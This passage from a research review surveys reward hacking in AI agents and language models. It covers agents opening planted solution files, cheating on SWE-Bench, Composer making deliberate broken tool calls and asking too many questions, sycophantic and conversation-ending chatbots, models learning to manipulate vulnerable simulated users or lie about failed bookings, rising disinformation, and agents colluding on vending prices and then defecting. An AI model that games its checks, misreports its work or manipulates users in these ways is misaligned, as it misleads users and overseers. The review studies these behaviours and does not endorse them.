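In most of these studies, researchers had to work out afterwards whether a model had cheated. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) instead planted a way to cheat and recorded which agents used it. They took 89 programming tasks that an agent solves by typing commands and added a folder called "admin" to each, as if somebody had left it there by accident. The folder contained the reference solution and the tests. A monitoring program logged any access to these files, so no person or model had to judge the agent's intentions.

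Each of five models attempted the tasks under five different instructions. The percentages show how often a model opened at least one of the planted files:

| Model | No warning | Asked not to exploit vulnerabilities | Warned of a leak | Told to avoid solutions and tests | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7 | 11.8 | 2.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7 | 17.4 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 0 |
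| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5 | 15.9 | 5.7 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9 | 25.0 | 5.7 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7 | 59.8 | 52.3 | 7.0 | 16.3 |

Roth and colleagues consider the second column the most realistic, because developers can ask an agent not to cheat but cannot describe a loophole they don't know about. This general request roughly halved the rate for four of the models, but Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the files more often when given it. In one run, Gemini reasoned about whether the reference solution was a vulnerability or the intended route, and concluded that it was the intended route.

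Precise prohibitions worked much better, though some agents read them narrowly. GLM-5.2 was told not to read the folder's contents, but it ran the scripts inside, reasoning that running a file was not the same as reading it. In a run without any warning, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, disclosed this in its final report, and offered to redo the work without them. The monitor still counts this as a hack, although a user who reads the report is much better off than one who receives a copied solution without comment.

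Roth and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds, since an agent might also cheat in ways that the monitor does not cover. The rates for the planted files alone could also be too high, because the monitor records that an agent opened a file, not whether it used the contents. The note in the folder explains what the files are for but, in the wording that Roth and colleagues print, does not forbid reading them. In the runs without a warning, an agent could reasonably have taken the folder for part of the project.

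Agents hacked more often on harder tasks, but usually not as a last resort. In runs where the agent received a general warning and opened a planted file, half of the first hacks came in the first quarter of the run. This is consistent with agents looking around at the start, finding the folder and using it.

In the text games of *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, agents exploited a bug in the game's code in 34.8 percent of runs, averaged over twelve models, but tampered with their opponent's instructions in only 3.8 percent. GLM-5.1 read the opponent's secret instructions in 60 percent of runs and a hidden solution in 10 percent. Telling models they would be replaced if they lost did not noticeably increase hacking, and Claude and Gemini hacked less when told this.

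The same study let three models play ten games of Wordle in a row and remember the earlier ones. They often needed several games to find the hidden solution, but once they had used it, they almost always used it again. Some of this is unsurprising, since a model that remembers where the file is can easily reopen it. The result matters for agents that learn from one long stream of experience, as Silver and Sutton propose, because an agent with a lasting memory has to find an exploit only once. When episodes are short and separate, an agent has to rediscover the exploit each time unless training has reinforced it.

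### Cheating on ordinary benchmarks

Experiments with planted loopholes show how an agent responds to a particular opportunity to cheat. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) looked for cheating without planting loopholes. They used language models to judge whether 3,810 successful runs on five existing benchmarks were genuine successes. A run counted as a violation only if the record showed how the agent had cheated, that it had cheated knowingly, and that the cheating bore on its grade.

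On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks from real software projects, the violation rate changed sharply from one model to the next. Among tasks that all the compared Anthropic models had passed, the share with a violation rose from 24 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73 percent for Claude Fable 5. It then fell to 11 percent for Claude Fable 5.1, on a somewhat smaller set of tasks. OpenAI's models went from 2 percent for GPT-5.1 to 68 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and then to zero for GPT-6 Astra. The agents had often looked up the official solution in the project's version history.

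The fall is encouraging, but its cause is unclear. Luo and colleagues took the runs from existing evaluations, in which the models did not all have the same tools or network access. The judges also count a success as genuine unless they find evidence against it, so they would miss well-hidden cheating. In a small check, the judges matched the human verdict on all 31 runs on which two researchers had agreed. Luo and colleagues found that the newer model's failures explain only part of the fall. Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer tasks than Fable 5, and Fable 5 had cheated on 12 of those, but it had also cheated on 67 percent of the 36 tasks that both models passed.

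Given such swings, a hacking rate shouldn't be treated as a fixed property of a model, or even of a company's models. The rate depends just as much on the benchmark. Luo and colleagues cite an earlier audit in which OpenAI's o3 hacked 30.4 percent of its runs on RE-Bench and 0.7 percent on HCAST. This may be because agents could see the scoring function on RE-Bench. Roth and colleagues ran four of their models on two other reward hacking tests, ImpossibleBench and EvilGenie. The models hacked at least 78 percent of the tasks on ImpossibleBench, where an agent can pass only by violating the specification, and at most 2 percent on EvilGenie. GLM-5.2 hacked the most of the four on the planted files but the least on ImpossibleBench.

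Cheating also makes it harder to measure what a model can do. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half of the time. In June 2026 METR put the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated. Counting a cheat as a success credits the model with work it did not do, but counting it as a failure may underrate a model that could have done the task without cheating.

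### From designed tests to the open world

Designed tests are most useful when they isolate a cause. Helff and colleagues removed the shortcut by changing only the verifier, and Arunkumar and colleagues could track the true score at every step. Developers of a fitness agent cannot track the true score, because nobody knows a user's true fitness from day to day. If the agent's reward rose, they would have to work out from indirect evidence whether the user's health had also improved.

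A designed test cannot measure how often an agent would find an exploit in the open world, because its designers decide how many loopholes there are and how easy they are to reach. An agent at a computer can open a forbidden folder in a second. A fitness agent that benefits from a shaken tracker must get someone to shake it, and may wait until the next day for the result. This could make exploits of physical sensors rarer than exploits of test files. But the open world also contains openings that no designer would think to include. Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could not have produced their radio, because someone would have had to include the radio waves from nearby PCs. The agents that broke into Hugging Face during an OpenAI evaluation in July 2026 also used a route that nobody had planted.

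Developers could bring some of the precision of designed tests to real products by introducing a known fault. They could give consenting volunteers trackers that, for example, add steps on bus journeys, and also record the volunteers' steps with a second device that doesn't affect the reward. If the agent began recommending bus journeys to this group and not to others, the developers would know that it had learned to exploit the fault and how much data it had needed. The result would apply only to that fault and that agent, and the agent might take longer to find a less obvious fault or never find it.

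## What have systems that learn from live users done?

Software companies can train on live users more easily than the makers of a fitness agent can, because their users react on screen within seconds or hours. Cursor, Meta and OpenAI have used these reactions in training and described how their models went wrong.

### Cursor's autocomplete

Cursor first used this method for Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and displays it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing a key. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average

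0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model gains by making a suggestion only when p is above 25 percent. Cursor's actual formula is more complicated and takes account of the size of the suggestion.

Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next update. The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28 percent higher. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted roughly as many suggestions as before and saw fewer unwanted ones.

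According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company optimised its assistant, Copilot, for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. So it also began to optimise for other things, including how many characters users accepted and then kept.

### How Composer learns from its users

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a similar method for Composer, Cursor's programming agent, which reads files, runs commands and edits code at a user's request. Cursor trains Composer mainly in simulated coding environments. These reproduce a user's computer well, but simulating the user is much harder, so Cursor added training with real users.

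In each cycle, Cursor records how users respond to the current version of its model and converts billions of tokens (fragments of text) from these interactions into rewards. It then adjusts the model's weights, runs the new version on its own benchmarks, and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. A cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day. Speed matters because the data should come from the version that Cursor is training. Jackson and colleagues warn that training on older data is more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

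Cursor ran an A/B test of the result on Composer 1.5, giving different users different versions and comparing the outcomes. Edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28 percent, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent, and response delays fell by 10.3 percent. These gains are small. If the percentages are relative and 20 percent of replies had drawn a dissatisfied message before, about 19.4 percent would have done so afterward. Jackson and colleagues do not give the number of users, the margins of error or the reward formula.

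### Two exploits in Composer

Cursor's Composer, which uses tools to read files and run commands, learned to make broken tool calls on purpose on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call, so Composer could avoid a negative reward by making one.

Suppose a success earns 1, a failure earns −1, and Composer solves a certain kind of task 20 percent of the time. An honest attempt then earns −0.6 on average, while a broken call has no effect on training because Cursor discards it. Training therefore makes honest attempts at these tasks less probable. Probabilities add up to 1, so other responses, including broken calls, become more probable. This can happen without any planning by Composer. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples. In this example, a broken call would now earn −1, less than the average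 for an honest attempt.

Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so code it did not write could not lower that part. Tab has a similar incentive, since showing no suggestion earns a reward of 0. This works for autocomplete because a programmer who sees no suggestion keeps typing. But a user who asks an agent to change code and gets a question back still needs the change made.

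Cursor wants Composer to ask questions when a request is ambiguous. The flaw was that asking one more question never lowered Composer's reward, however many it had already asked. Jackson and colleagues write that editing would have dropped steeply if they had kept the rule. They noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function to stop it, but they do not explain the new rule.

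Both exploits are gaming, because Composer did not change Cursor's training code. Its broken calls worked because the data processing dropped evidence of failure, and its questions worked because of a flaw in the reward formula.

### Do live users make cheating harder?

Jackson and colleagues consider reward hacking a bigger risk in live training than in simulation, but also harder for the model to get away with. They argue that a model that cheats in simulation just gets a higher score, and nothing beyond the benchmark exposes it. Real users are trying to get work done and are less forgiving, so they argue that each attempted hack in effect becomes a bug report.

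The claim about simulations is too strong, because developers can inspect a simulated run or test it with a second verifier, as Helff and colleagues did with their train puzzles. Cursor itself found reward hacking in synthetic tasks for Composer 2.5, a later version, according to Pulse 2.0's news report *Cursor*. Live training does avoid one weakness of simulation. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano said that the model can sometimes detect that it is in a fake environment and then tries tricks to get a better reward.

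The claim about users depends on whether their complaints affect the reward. A user who received a broken tool call may well have been annoyed, but Cursor discarded the example. Jackson and colleagues say monitoring caught the excess questions, and they do not say that user complaints led them to either exploit. They also argue that if the reward captures what users want, raising it improves the model by definition. This is correct, but reward hacking is a problem only when the reward fails to capture what users want.

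Users can also object only to problems they notice. Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. That is long enough for users to find that a program crashes, but too short for them to discover a security flaw that causes trouble next year. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback on longer tasks to be rarer but clearer, because users will judge a finished piece of work. Their claim is therefore plausible for failures that appear quickly, but it is unclear whether such repairs would keep working against a more capable agent. Cursor is also reporting on its own product, and its report can include only the exploits it found.

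### Meta's reward for hearts

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports figures for Meta's chatbot, Meta AI. Users can hold a finger on a reply and choose a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. Only about 0.1 percent of messages receive one. For a user who wants company, the heart is close to a reward for a real-world outcome, because the conversation is itself the outcome. A user who wants medical advice, however, is rating the reply before trying the advice.

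Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they correlated with continued use. When the share of a new user's messages that received hearts was 10 percentage points higher on the first day, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8 percent higher. The same difference in thumbs-ups went with 5 percent higher odds. Hearts may not be what brought users back, since people who already like the chatbot may give more hearts and return more often.

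Hearts are too rare to train on directly, so the researchers built a reward model that predicts them. They trained it on a million past exchanges, raising the share with hearts to 10 percent to give the model enough positive examples. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its predictions had a 0.95 correlation with changes in the actual rate of hearts. But Meta had not directly optimised any of those versions for hearts, so the correlation could not show how accurate the predictions would stay once a chatbot was trained to increase them.

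They then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. In each, the reward for helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and the reward for safety a weight of 0.3. The weight on predicted hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Finally, they randomly assigned live users to the three versions and collected at least a million prompts for each:

| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
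| Hearts per million prompts (approximate) | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7 percent at the lower weight (95 percent confidence interval about 1 to 19 percent) and by 28 percent at the higher one (19 to 37 percent). Han and colleagues calculated these intervals as if all prompts were independent, although they had assigned each user to one version and a user can send many prompts. The real uncertainty is probably larger, which matters most for the smaller gain because its interval already comes close to zero.

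The helpfulness score comes from a separate model trained on annotators' comparisons of answers. If the score uses the standard scale for such models, the drop of 0.25 at the higher weight means annotators would prefer the original chatbot's reply about 56 percent of the time. Safety violations rose by a similar amount at both weights. Han and colleagues had noticed that the heart predictor sometimes gave justified refusals low scores, because users seldom give hearts to a chatbot that refuses their requests.

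The chatbot also began ending conversations for no reason. People often give a heart as they sign off, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The version with the highest weight repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

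Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking only at the higher weight, but at the lower weight the share of replies with "bye" had already nearly tripled and follow-up questions had halved. A developer who looked only for absurd repetition would have missed this change.

Replies that said goodbye can't account for most of the extra hearts. At the higher weight, the share of replies containing "bye" rose by about 2 percentage points. If each of those extra replies was twice as likely to earn a heart, they would have raised the total by only about 2 percent, but Meta observed a 28 percent rise. Han and colleagues attribute most of the effect to a more cheerful tone, and the largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Whether the change in tone is reward hacking depends on what users want. It may benefit people who want encouragement without helping those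 who need correct information, and the predictor was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a related fault in an update to GPT-4o, which the company finished rolling out to all ChatGPT users on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

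The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In what it calls an early assessment, OpenAI says it believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited flattery. It adds that user ratings probably amplified the shift, because they can favour more agreeable answers. OpenAI describes no experiment that removed only the ratings, so how much they contributed is uncertain. Han and colleagues' test isolates the effect of user feedback better, because their three versions differed only in the weight on hearts.

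The new version did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations before the release, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks did not test for flattery. OpenAI went ahead because of the positive signals from users.

Those A/B tests measure, among other things, the rate of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had also used as a reward. If users rate flattery highly, training on their ratings produces more of it, and a test that counts the same ratings will show an improvement. The tests were therefore poorly suited to catching flattery, though they could catch many other faults.

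Within two days of the full release, OpenAI could see from early usage, user feedback and other signals that the model was not behaving as intended. The company changed the model's standing instructions that Sunday night and started to restore the earlier version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. This supports Cursor's view that live users expose faults, but here they did so only after release. In its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. It also said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

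### Watch time and stated interest

Video platforms have dealt with this problem for longer, because their recommender systems learn from what people watch, like and share. A platform can record viewing time as accurately as a shop records sales, but viewers may regret the time they spent watching. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) therefore separates plentiful behavioural signals, such as clicks and skips, from much scarcer questionnaire answers, which it treats as a direct reflection of satisfaction.

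Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) compares the interests Meta inferred for Facebook users with the interests those users reported. Meta interrupted randomly chosen viewing sessions to ask how well the last video matched the user's interests, on a scale from 1 to 5. When Meta's rules of thumb identified a video as a true interest, the user agreed only 48.3 percent of the time.

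Meta's figures for accuracy, precision and recall together imply that about 39 percent of the surveyed videos matched users' interests, which is how often random picks would have been right. The old rules did only modestly better. These figures don't measure watch time directly, but Meta says that systems trained only on watch time and similar signals tend to favour short-term value over lasting interests.

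Meta then trained a model to predict the survey answers and used its score as one more input to the ranking. When the model predicted a match, it was right 63.2 percent of the time. In an A/B test with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4 percent, low ratings fell by 6.84 percent, and total engagement rose by 5.2 percent. Since Meta was able to improve both satisfaction and engagement, the old ranking had not been making the best possible tradeoff between them.

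However, Meta used similar survey questions for both training and testing, much as OpenAI did with thumbs ratings. Users who say a video matches their interests may still wish they had stopped watching earlier.

### Manipulation of simulated users

A chatbot trained on ratings could also learn to manipulate the people who give them. Researchers can't ethically train a model to do this to real users, so Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, used language models to play the users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training that behaved well in nearly all their tests. In each round, it talked to simulated users, received positive or negative ratings, and was more likely to repeat what had earned good ones. They used four settings:

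| Setting | What the simulated user does | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rewards encouragement | To encourage it |
| Booking help | Asks for a booking and cannot see that the booking tool has failed | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on actions | Is unsure about a harmful step, and gives better ratings after taking it | To leave out the risks, so that the user takes the step |
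| Political questions | Reveals a political opinion | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme as training continued. Williams and colleagues call it feedback gaming. They note that it can also count as feedback tampering, a term from Everitt and colleagues, because the model influences the people whose ratings set its reward. They found similar results with Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

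Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy-talk experiment with only 2 percent of users rewarding encouragement to take drugs, because it is unrealistic to assume that every user would. The model saw a short background for each user, which described the vulnerable users as gullible or dependent and the others as independent. It learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the vulnerable users while still advising the rest properly. It also learned to do this when the backgrounds did not indicate who was gullible.

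The ratings from the other 98 percent of users don't stop the model from learning to encourage the vulnerable ones, because a neural network can respond differently to users with different backgrounds. Encouraging the vulnerable users raises their ratings without lowering anyone else's.

Such targeting is hard to find. If 2 percent of conversations involve vulnerable users, a reviewer who reads 100 random conversations will see two on average, and about 13 percent of the time will see none. Standard benchmarks for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between the original model and the one trained with 2 percent vulnerable users.

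Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data did little to reduce it, even when this made up as much as 75 percent of the training data, though it improved the benchmark scores. The researchers also had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting it led the model to switch from lying about bookings to discouraging users from making them, which was harder for the filter to recognise.

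When Williams and colleagues let the trained model write out its reasoning, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. They caution that such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answers.

The main limitation is that the researchers wrote the instructions that made simulated users reward harmful answers. They admit that the setting in which the model advises users on actions is unrealistic. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real people in less serious situations. Their experiments show that a model can learn through ordinary training to find and target a small vulnerable group, but they do not show how large that group is among real users.

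### What live tests, simulations and company reports can establish

A randomised live test such as Meta's is the best evidence that a change in the reward caused a change in what users did. It cannot show that users benefited unless the researchers also measure something the model was not trained on. An A/B test comparing Williams and colleagues' manipulative models with the original model on the ratings used in training would have favoured the manipulative models, because the simulated users rated them more highly.

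Live tests can also miss harm to a small group. If a new model makes 2 percent of users 10 percent worse off on some measure, the average for all users falls by only 0.2 percent. In Meta's test of the chatbot, a million prompts per version gave a margin of error of about plus or minus 9 percent. Meta would have needed roughly 2,000 times as many prompts to reduce that to 0.2 percent. Examining the vulnerable users separately would be far more efficient, but the company would need to know who they were.

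In a simulation, researchers know which users are vulnerable and whether the booking failed, so they can see exactly when ratings do not match outcomes. They can also repeat the experiment with 2 percent or 50 percent of users being vulnerable. But like other designed tests, a simulation cannot establish how often the problem arises in a real product.

Only the companies can see most of what happens in their own training, so their reports are valuable despite the conflict of interest. Cursor and OpenAI had little reason to invent embarrassing faults, so it is reasonable to believe the ones they reported. Their claims of improvement deserve more caution, because outsiders cannot check them. For example, Jackson and colleagues say that they stabilised Composer's editing rate, but a stable rate does not show that Composer now asks questions only when it needs to. Cursor could test this by asking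 programmers who don't know the reward to judge whether a random sample of those questions was necessary.

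## What if the measure is accurate but incomplete?

Hearts and thumbs-ups are doubtful measures because people can like a reply that doesn't help them. An accountant or an election official can count profit, sales or votes correctly, but a correct profit figure doesn't show whether the agent told customers the truth, obeyed the law or harmed people who had no part in the sale. An agent rewarded only for profit has no incentive to be honest, obey the law or avoid such harm unless doing so also increases profit. Better counting would not help, because this problem would remain even without the measurement errors that make the highest-scoring plan look better than it is.

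### Paying for one task among several

Economists found the same problem in contracts between people. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) considers teachers whose pay depends on test scores. It mentions a teacher in South Carolina who improved her performance rating by giving her classes answers to a statewide test. Her pupils' scores were inflated, but a bonus can do harm even when scores are accurate. If the test covers basic skills but not creative thinking, the bonus gives teachers a reason to shift effort from creative thinking to basic skills.

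For a teacher who is indifferent to risk, the best bonus per unit of tested skill in their model is

bonus = B₁ − k × B₂

Here B₁ is the value of a little more effort on basic skills, B₂ is the value of a little more effort on thinking skills, and k is how much effort the teacher takes away from thinking skills for each extra unit of effort on basic skills. If B₁ is 10, B₂ is 8 and k is 0.5, the best bonus is 6. If B₂ is 20 instead, the best bonus is zero, even though the test measures basic skills accurately. If teaching one skill makes it easier to teach the other, k is negative and the best bonus is above 10.

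Holmstrom and Milgrom also explain why people who renovate their homes rarely pay builders a bonus for finishing on time. They assume that the job is worthless if the builder puts no effort into qualities that nobody can measure, such as attention to detail. They also assume that the builder can shift effort freely between these qualities and speed. Any bonus for speed then draws all the effort to speed, so a fixed wage is best. The fixed wage works only because they also assume that people will do some work without a bonus.

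An agent that learns only from reward has no such willingness to work, and a constant reward would teach it nothing. A language model, however, has already learned a great deal before anyone puts it in charge of a shop. Its developers could tell it to run the shop without training it on the shop's profit, which is roughly equivalent to a fixed wage. Its honesty would then depend on its earlier training.

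### When a reward omits something people value

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, ask how bad the result can get if an agent optimises an incomplete reward without limit. They describe the world by a set of attributes. A person's utility rises with every attribute, but the reward includes only some of them and rises with each one it includes. Resources are limited, so beyond some point the agent can increase one attribute only by reducing another. The reward function stays fixed, and the agent keeps increasing the reward until it approaches its highest possible value.

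Their first result is that if this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. Suppose a shop agent rewarded for profit settled on a policy that was still somewhat honest. It could give up a little more honesty and turn the freed resources into profit, so its reward was not yet at its maximum.

The lowest possible value may be tolerable, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a condition under which the outcome is disastrous. For any level of utility, the feasible states that provide at least that level must form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable. If this condition holds and at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough, optimising any incomplete reward eventually lowers the person's utility below any chosen level.

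A two-attribute example shows how this happens. Let P be a shop's profit and H its honesty towards customers, and suppose that a person's utility is P + H. The shop's limits are

H + P²/10 ≤ 10, with P at least 0

The reward is P alone. As the agent raises it, the other numbers change as follows:

| Profit (the reward) | Honesty | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |
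| 20 | −30 | −10 |
| 30 | −80 | −50 |

The first unit of profit lowers honesty by only 0.1 units, perhaps because the agent drops a minor caveat from its product descriptions. The twentieth lowers it by 3.9, and by then the agent might be inventing safety certificates. Utility peaks at a profit of 5, but the reward gives the agent no reason to stop there. If the law kept honesty from falling below 5, profit would stop at about 7.1 and utility at about 12.1, still higher than at the start. The size of the loss therefore depends on how far the omitted attribute can fall.

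Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a recommender system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. If the reward includes only two of these, utility eventually falls below its starting level, whichever two the designers choose.

The theorem describes the end of a process that real agents may never complete, and it doesn't predict when utility will start to fall. A weak agent might stop near a profit of 5, having only raised utility. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the loss disappears if the agent leaves every omitted attribute unchanged, though they acknowledge that this is hard to arrange when the attributes are many and unknown. This restriction can also prevent useful work. In the shop example, the agent could not earn any profit, because every unit of profit requires some loss of honesty.

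### Meta's advertising model

Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, report a large live test of a model trained on a commercial measure, the click-through rate, which is the share of views that lead to a click. Meta offers a tool that suggests new versions of advertisers' text, and advertisers can choose which to run.

The researchers collected past ads that differed only in their text and trained a reward model to predict which version had attracted more clicks per view. They then used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to write text that the reward model scored highly. They had to penalize length because the model tended to write overly long ads. The resulting model, AdLlama, learned from clicks on older ads and received no click data on its own ads.

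For ten weeks in early 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or a model trained to imitate a set of selected ads. Advertisers with AdLlama had a 6.7 percent higher click-through rate (about 3.3 percent instead of 3.1). The standard error implies a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.7 to 13 percent, so the gain is probably real but could be very small. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5 percent more versions of their ads, which suggests they liked the suggestions.

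Jiang and colleagues call the gain a substantial improvement in the advertisers' return on investment. But advertisers mostly want purchases, and the researchers measured clicks because purchases are too rare to give a clear signal. Suppose 100,000 views used to bring 3,100 clicks and 155 purchases, and now bring 3,300 clicks. If the extra visitors buy as often as the others, purchases rise to 165. If they click out of curiosity and leave, purchases stay at 155, and an advertiser who pays by the click is worse off. The reported results also don't cover whether the ads were accurate or whether Facebook's users were glad to see them. Advertisers had to approve each text, so they could reject false claims about their products, but they had less reason to reject an ad that was merely irritating.

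Developers might try to solve this by rewarding both clicks and purchases. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a simple case in which rewarding a means as well as the end fails badly. To reach a valuable goal, the agent has to pass through a slightly undesirable intermediate state. After reaching the goal, it must spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. If the reward for the goal is large and the measure gives even a small reward for the intermediate state, the agent earns the most by staying in that state forever. The example is deliberately extreme, with a much longer wait than most shops have between sales.

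### Models tuned to win over an audience

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) checked how training models to please an audience affected their honesty, which the Meta test did not check. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news. GPT-4o-mini simulated twenty people with different biographies, who each read two versions and chose one. El and Zou then trained each model on the versions that the majority preferred. A second method, which usually won more often, also trained the model to predict the audience's comments.

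Another language model, GPT-4o, checked 1,024 texts per task for misconduct. These are some of the results for the second method, where a win rate of 50 percent would mean no improvement over the original model:

| Model and task | Win rate | Misconduct | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | Misrepresenting the product | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
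| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

One trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention the material. Another reported 80 deaths in a bombing, but the news article gave the toll as at least 78. The models had instructions to stay truthful, but the simulated audience could not check their claims, so an appealing made-up detail could win the audience over as easily as a true one.

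El and Zou describe the first row as a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, from about 23 pitches to about 27. When GPT-4o checked the original model's pitches three times, its count ranged from 18 to 26, so this rise could easily be noise. The rise in Qwen's disinformation, from about 17 posts to 49, is much more convincing.

Misconduct rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of misconduct. The exception was Llama's disinformation on social media. The pattern was weaker when El and Zou described the simulated people by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies. Populist language and misrepresentation still rose on average, but disinformation in elections did not, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. So training on an audience's choices can make a model less honest, but doesn't always.

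El and Zou tested whether the gains carried over to real people by showing them pairs of product descriptions. People preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2 percent, which is close to the simulated result. This confirms that the training made the pitches more persuasive, but not that real buyers reward false claims. El and Zou note that people could use outside knowledge to penalise made-up claims.

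### Pricing algorithms that avoid competition

Sellers can also raise profit at their customers' expense without saying anything false. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano and colleagues let simple reinforcement learning algorithms set prices in a simulated market. Each algorithm's reward was its own firm's profit, and each could see the previous round's prices. The algorithms could not communicate and were not told to cooperate, but they learned to keep prices well above the competitive level. They typically earned 70 to 90 percent of the extra profit a perfect cartel would have made.

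The researchers then forced one algorithm to cut its price. Its rival cut prices too, and both gradually returned to the high price. Suppose each firm earns 100 a day at the high price, and a firm that undercuts its rival earns 150 on the first day but 60 on each of the next three, during the price war. Over four days, the firm would earn 330 by undercutting and 400 by leaving its price alone. An algorithm can learn from its own profits that undercutting earns less, without any concept of a cartel.

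The simulated algorithms often needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn, and real markets are less stable. The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations, which Assad and colleagues studied in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024). They could not observe which stations used pricing software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in how a station set its prices. Where two stations competed, margins rose if both had apparently adopted the software but not if only one had. There was no such rise at stations without local competitors. This is consistent with the software weakening competition, but the researchers could not examine the software, so they could not tell whether it had learned from profit or followed rules written by people.

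### Agents told to maximise a bank balance

Vending-Bench, a test by the company Andon Labs, shows what recent language models do when they are told to make money. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes an agent that runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. It negotiates with suppliers, sets prices and handles refund requests, and its score is the money it has at the end. At least one version of the instructions told the model to do whatever it took to maximise its balance. The balance is not a training reward, because the models' weights don't change during the test.

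In the competitive version, several models run neighbouring machines and can email one another. In July 2026 the competitors were OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. According to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026), all three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle when Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its price to $2.14. If 300 customers had each bought one bottle, an even split at $2.15 would have earned each agent $65, while Sol would have earned $192 by attracting all of them at $2.14.

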